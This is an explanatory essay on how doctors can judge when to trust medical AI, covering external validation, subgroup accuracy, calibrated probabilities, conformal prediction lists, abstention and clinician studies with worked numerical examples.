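A doctor who can't explain an AI's output can still find out how often the AI is right. Sceptics of explanations think she should base her confidence on that, much as doctors prescribe drugs that did well in trials even when they don't know how the drugs work. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to check AI systems against real outcomes and certify their performance, instead of attaching explanations to individual outputs. But McCradden points out that even the best systems will sometimes be wrong, and clinicians need to be able to reject the wrong predictions. A certificate doesn't show which predictions are wrong, so developers have also built systems that signal uncertainty about individual cases, for example by giving a probability or refusing to answer.

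### Testing a model where doctors will use it

Developers usually first test a model on patients they held back from the training data. Because these patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, the result almost always overstates how well the model will do elsewhere, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026). External validation, which uses patients from other hospitals, is a harder test. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But in external validation at one large academic centre, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

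Good results at one outside hospital don't guarantee good results at the next. Before anyone acts on the model's output, a hospital can run the model on its own recent patients whose diagnoses it already knows. It can also test the model together with the staff who will use it, because testing the model alone doesn't show how often it corrects or misleads them. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced doctors looked for fractures on children's X-rays with and without AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%.

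A model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of its users' accuracy. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model diagnosed no better than doctors using conventional resources, although the model alone did better than both groups.

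Only a trial that follows patients can show whether using the AI makes them healthier. Such trials sometimes find no benefit from an accurate system. In Copenhagen, the system was more accurate than the dispatchers, but its alerts didn't help them. These trials are also rare. A review that Abdelqader and colleagues cite found that few studies reporting that AI matched or beat clinicians had followed patients forward in time, and fewer still had randomised them.

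A model that passes every test can also get worse later, when the hospital changes its laboratory equipment or starts treating different patients. Abdelqader and colleagues say that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it, and that nobody systematically re-evaluates most tools in use. Monitoring can catch a decline if somebody establishes the correct answers. Suppose a hospital confirms 100 diagnoses a month and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Errors rise from about 10 to 20 a month, which should stand out within a month or two. If the hospital confirms only 10 diagnoses a month, it needs ten months to collect as much evidence.

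Finally, a model can pass validation while predicting the wrong thing. To decide which patients needed extra help, American health systems used an algorithm that predicted health care costs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Checking its predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem.

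### When the average doesn't fit the patient

Suppose a model labels one mole from each of 1,000 patients and is right for 900 of them. It is right for 70 of the 100 patients with dark skin (70%) and 830 of the other 900 (about 92%). A doctor who knows only the overall accuracy of 90% will think the chance of error for a patient with dark skin is 10%, when it is 30%.

This could easily lead her to the wrong decision. If she is right about 80% of moles on dark skin, she should usually trust her own judgement over the model's for this patient, but the 90% figure suggests the opposite. If she deferred to the model, she would get 10 more moles wrong in every 100 such patients. An explanation probably wouldn't help her see this, since a heat map of one photograph can't show that the model does worse on dark skin.

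Abdelqader and colleagues report that dermatology models trained mostly on light skin underperform on darker skin. But the dermatologists who label the training images are also less accurate on dark skin, so a doctor who learns about the model's weakness shouldn't assume she does better. She needs to know how accurate both the model and doctors are for patients like hers.

Developers can report accuracy by subgroup, but the figures for small groups are uncertain. If a model gets 70 out of 100 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. If it gets 14 out of 20 right, the plausible range is 48% to 85%. A patient also belongs to many groups at once. If she has three relevant traits that each occur independently in a tenth of patients, a study of 1,000 people will include about one person with all three.

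### Calibrated probabilities

A probability can vary from patient to patient, unlike an accuracy figure. It is calibrated if it matches how often the model turns out to be right. Of all the outputs the model gives 80%, about 80% should be correct:

P(output is correct | stated probability = p) = p

Calibration is different from the ability to rank patients. If one in ten patients has a disease, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. If a model ranks every patient correctly, halving all its risks would preserve the ranking but make the risks wrong. Abdelqader and colleagues say that developers often neglect calibration, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and often wrong when highly confident.

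Calibration is also an average. If the mole model gave every label a probability of 90%, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 patients, even though only 70% of its labels for those with dark skin are correct.

A new population can also make calibrated probabilities wrong. Suppose that half of the moles a model assesses at a specialist clinic are melanomas, and that when it gives a mole an 80% chance of melanoma, it is right 80% of the time. A family doctor then uses it where only one mole in ten is a melanoma. At the clinic, the model's findings raised the odds of melanoma from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. For the family doctor, the same findings raise them from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, so the model's "80%" now means about 31%. (This assumes that melanomas and harmless moles look the same in both places.)

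Even a well-calibrated model is wrong on five of every hundred outputs it labels 95% certain, and the doctor sees the same 95% on those five as on the others.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. Developers first run the model on a calibration set, a group of patients with known diagnoses who weren't in its training data. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500. For each case, the developers calculate a score for how far off the model was, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the correct diagnosis.

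Suppose there are 99 such patients and the developers want lists that include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, say 0.85. For a new mole, the model gives melanoma 55%, dysplastic naevus 30%, and two other diagnoses 10% and 5%. Their scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the list contains only melanoma and dysplastic naevus.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, gives the guarantee in this form:

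P(right answer is in the list) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the developers have chosen, 10% in the example.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says, in an example, that a 95% list containing diseases B and D means the disease is B or D with 95% probability, which is too strong a claim for an individual patient. Suppose a system with a 90% guarantee lists every diagnosis for half of its patients and only one for the rest. The long lists always include the right diagnosis, so the single diagnoses can be wrong 20% of the time without breaking the guarantee. A doctor who sees one diagnosis labelled "90% guaranteed" would underestimate the risk of error.

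The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee could encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. With 19 calibration patients and a 90% guarantee, about one calibration set in twenty would produce lists that are right less than 77% of the time. With 499 patients, the figure is about 88%.

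A list of possible diagnoses can still show doubt that a single label hides. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the list included the correct answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the list contained three possible subtypes, a sign that she needed another test before treatment. But longer lists include the correct answer more often simply because they contain more diagnoses. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the model's lists with experts' lists for the same cells and found that the model's lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

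It is also unclear what a doctor should do with the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use one is "underdefined", because the theory guarantees how often the list includes the correct answer but does not specify how to choose from it.

### Unfamiliar patients and refusals to answer

Software can also warn a doctor that her patient is unlike the people in the training data. The simplest check is whether each of the patient's values, such as age, falls within the range in that data, so it would flag a child if the model was trained on adults. More complex checks measure how far the whole combination of values, or the image, is from the training examples.

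An output may be correct despite such a warning, since unusual lighting may make a photograph unfamiliar without affecting the diagnosis. Errors can also occur without a warning. For example, a patient with a new infection could have a chest X-ray that looks just like ordinary pneumonia.

The system can decline to answer instead of warning the doctor. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends that advisory systems give suggestions only when they are confident enough, because doctors have to verify every suggestion.

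Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 moles, then is set to withhold labels for the 200 it is least confident about, which include 60 of the mistakes. Its error rate falls from 10% overall to 5% on the moles it still labels. But the doctor has to assess the other 200, probably the hardest ones, without its help. The 40 remaining mistakes are all in labels given with higher confidence, and she may check these less carefully because she knows the system withholds labels when its confidence is low.

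Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this approach with emergency department records from two hospitals. When the model was more accurate than the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than the clinicians achieved alone. But Brown and colleagues used a set of rules to simulate how the clinicians responded to the AI, and they acknowledge that a system for spotting bad predictions may itself fail on new data.

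### What clinicians did when the AI declined

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the effect of withholding some AI predictions from 259 clinicians. As in their earlier experiment with heat maps, the clinicians assessed three possible causes of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three patients unaided and then six with AI. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones, because a real system would also withhold some correct predictions. The table covers the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

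| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Refusals recovered 9 of the 10 points lost in diagnosis and 5 of the 12 lost in treatment. In the earlier experiment, heat maps recovered only 2.3 of 11.3 points. This comparison makes refusals look more effective than they would be in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and it would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence. The researchers also compared each group only with no AI, not with the other group.

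The increase in missed treatments is the most worrying result. Before they could continue, the clinicians had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but some may still have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment for respiratory failure may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. Experience with these tools might therefore help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

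### What clinicians did with confidence scores

There is less evidence that a confidence score helps clinicians reject wrong advice. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan's *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from a model that was right 81% of the time. They trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer when they saw a score below 90% than when they saw no score. This extra caution would be useful if it applied mainly to wrong advice, but the researchers didn't analyze right and wrong advice separately.

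They blame overreliance for a drop of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy when the score was high. The evidence for this is weak because everyone saw the conditions in the same order. Accuracy dropped more when the score was low, but that drop wasn't statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller drop being significant. The abstract says that high scores substantially increased trust, but that increase wasn't significant either.

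In a smaller study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody saw the predictions without a score, so the score may have prevented some errors, but it didn't prevent them all. Lay people in Xu and colleagues' mole experiment also saw the model's confidence and still followed many of its wrong labels.

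Other studies measured trust or speed. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed the AI's outlines of disease on scans. Showing them the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the time per review from 45 seconds to 39. As with explanations, these gains are useful only if the physicians still catch the AI's mistakes.

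Radiologists have also made poor use of probabilities by relying on them too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds that many of them overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements, although they had been told the scores were well calibrated.

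An invented example shows why independence matters. Suppose that half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and that a radiologist and an AI each look at one patient's X-ray and estimate an 80% chance of it, or odds of 4 to 1. If they relied on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both were responding to the same shadow, the combined estimate should stay close to 80%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid mistakes such as counting the same evidence twice, it is usually better for either the radiologist or the AI to assess a case alone than for the radiologist to assess it with AI help.

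A confidence score also helps little if the AI and the clinician find the same cases difficult. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers overall, but it didn't make them more accurate because it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

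A 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues gave a more favourable result. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites it as evidence that AI help makes diagnoses more accurate when it includes confidence scores. McCradden cites the same study as evidence that clinicians trust AI too much. Both could be right, since confidence scores can improve average accuracy and still leave clinicians vulnerable to wrong advice.

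### Something to argue with

Defenders of explanations can reply that a score doesn't show a doctor where her reasoning differs from the model's. If she thinks a mole is harmless and the screen shows "melanoma, 85%", she can only accept or reject the number. If the screen also gave "irregular border" as a reason, she could at least look for one. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* supports part of this reply. The cardiologists in the study tended to trust their own experience when they disagreed with the model, and the paper suggests that knowing the model was more accurate may not have been enough to change their minds. It recommends giving doctors both reasons and probabilities.

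The reply applies less well to lists of diagnoses. A doctor who sees "melanoma or dysplastic naevus" can look for features that distinguish the two, or order a biopsy because the photograph is inconclusive. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, similarly recommends treating an ambiguous list as a reason for closer monitoring or more tests, not for a change of treatment.

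However, a doctor needs to know which facts the model received as well as the probability it gives, so that she doesn't count any of them twice. Suppose the model gives a mole a 20% chance of being a melanoma, and the patient says it has doubled in size. If such growth is three times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles that otherwise look the same, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. But if the model's inputs already included the growth, the probability is still 20%. The developer can supply a list of inputs for any black box, so this doesn't require a heat map.

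Some researchers have tried to explain the uncertainty itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their reliance on it more than a general account of its reasoning did. Feature attributions can sometimes also indicate where a model might fail. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* found that the model's least confident wrong predictions had flat attributions, with no single factor standing out. But the low confidence was already a warning, so the attributions may have added little.

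An explanation adds more if it can expose mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Of the 800 moles the model labeled, it got 40 wrong. If explanations look odd for 16 of the wrong labels and 76 of the 760 right ones, an odd explanation raises the chance of error from 5% to about 17%. If they look odd for only 4 of the wrong labels and the same 76 right ones, the chance stays at 5%, and the doctor learns nothing from the explanation beyond what she knew from the score.

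Showing both could also make matters worse, because a reassuring explanation may cancel out a justified warning. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that good explanations may partly make up for the trust an AI loses by being unreliable, which is dangerous if the AI deserved to lose that trust. In the blood-cell study, some wrong predictions came with low uncertainty, and explanations of that uncertainty had mixed effects on the experts' confidence. In four cases, experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the reasons given for the model's uncertainty matched their own reasons for doubt.
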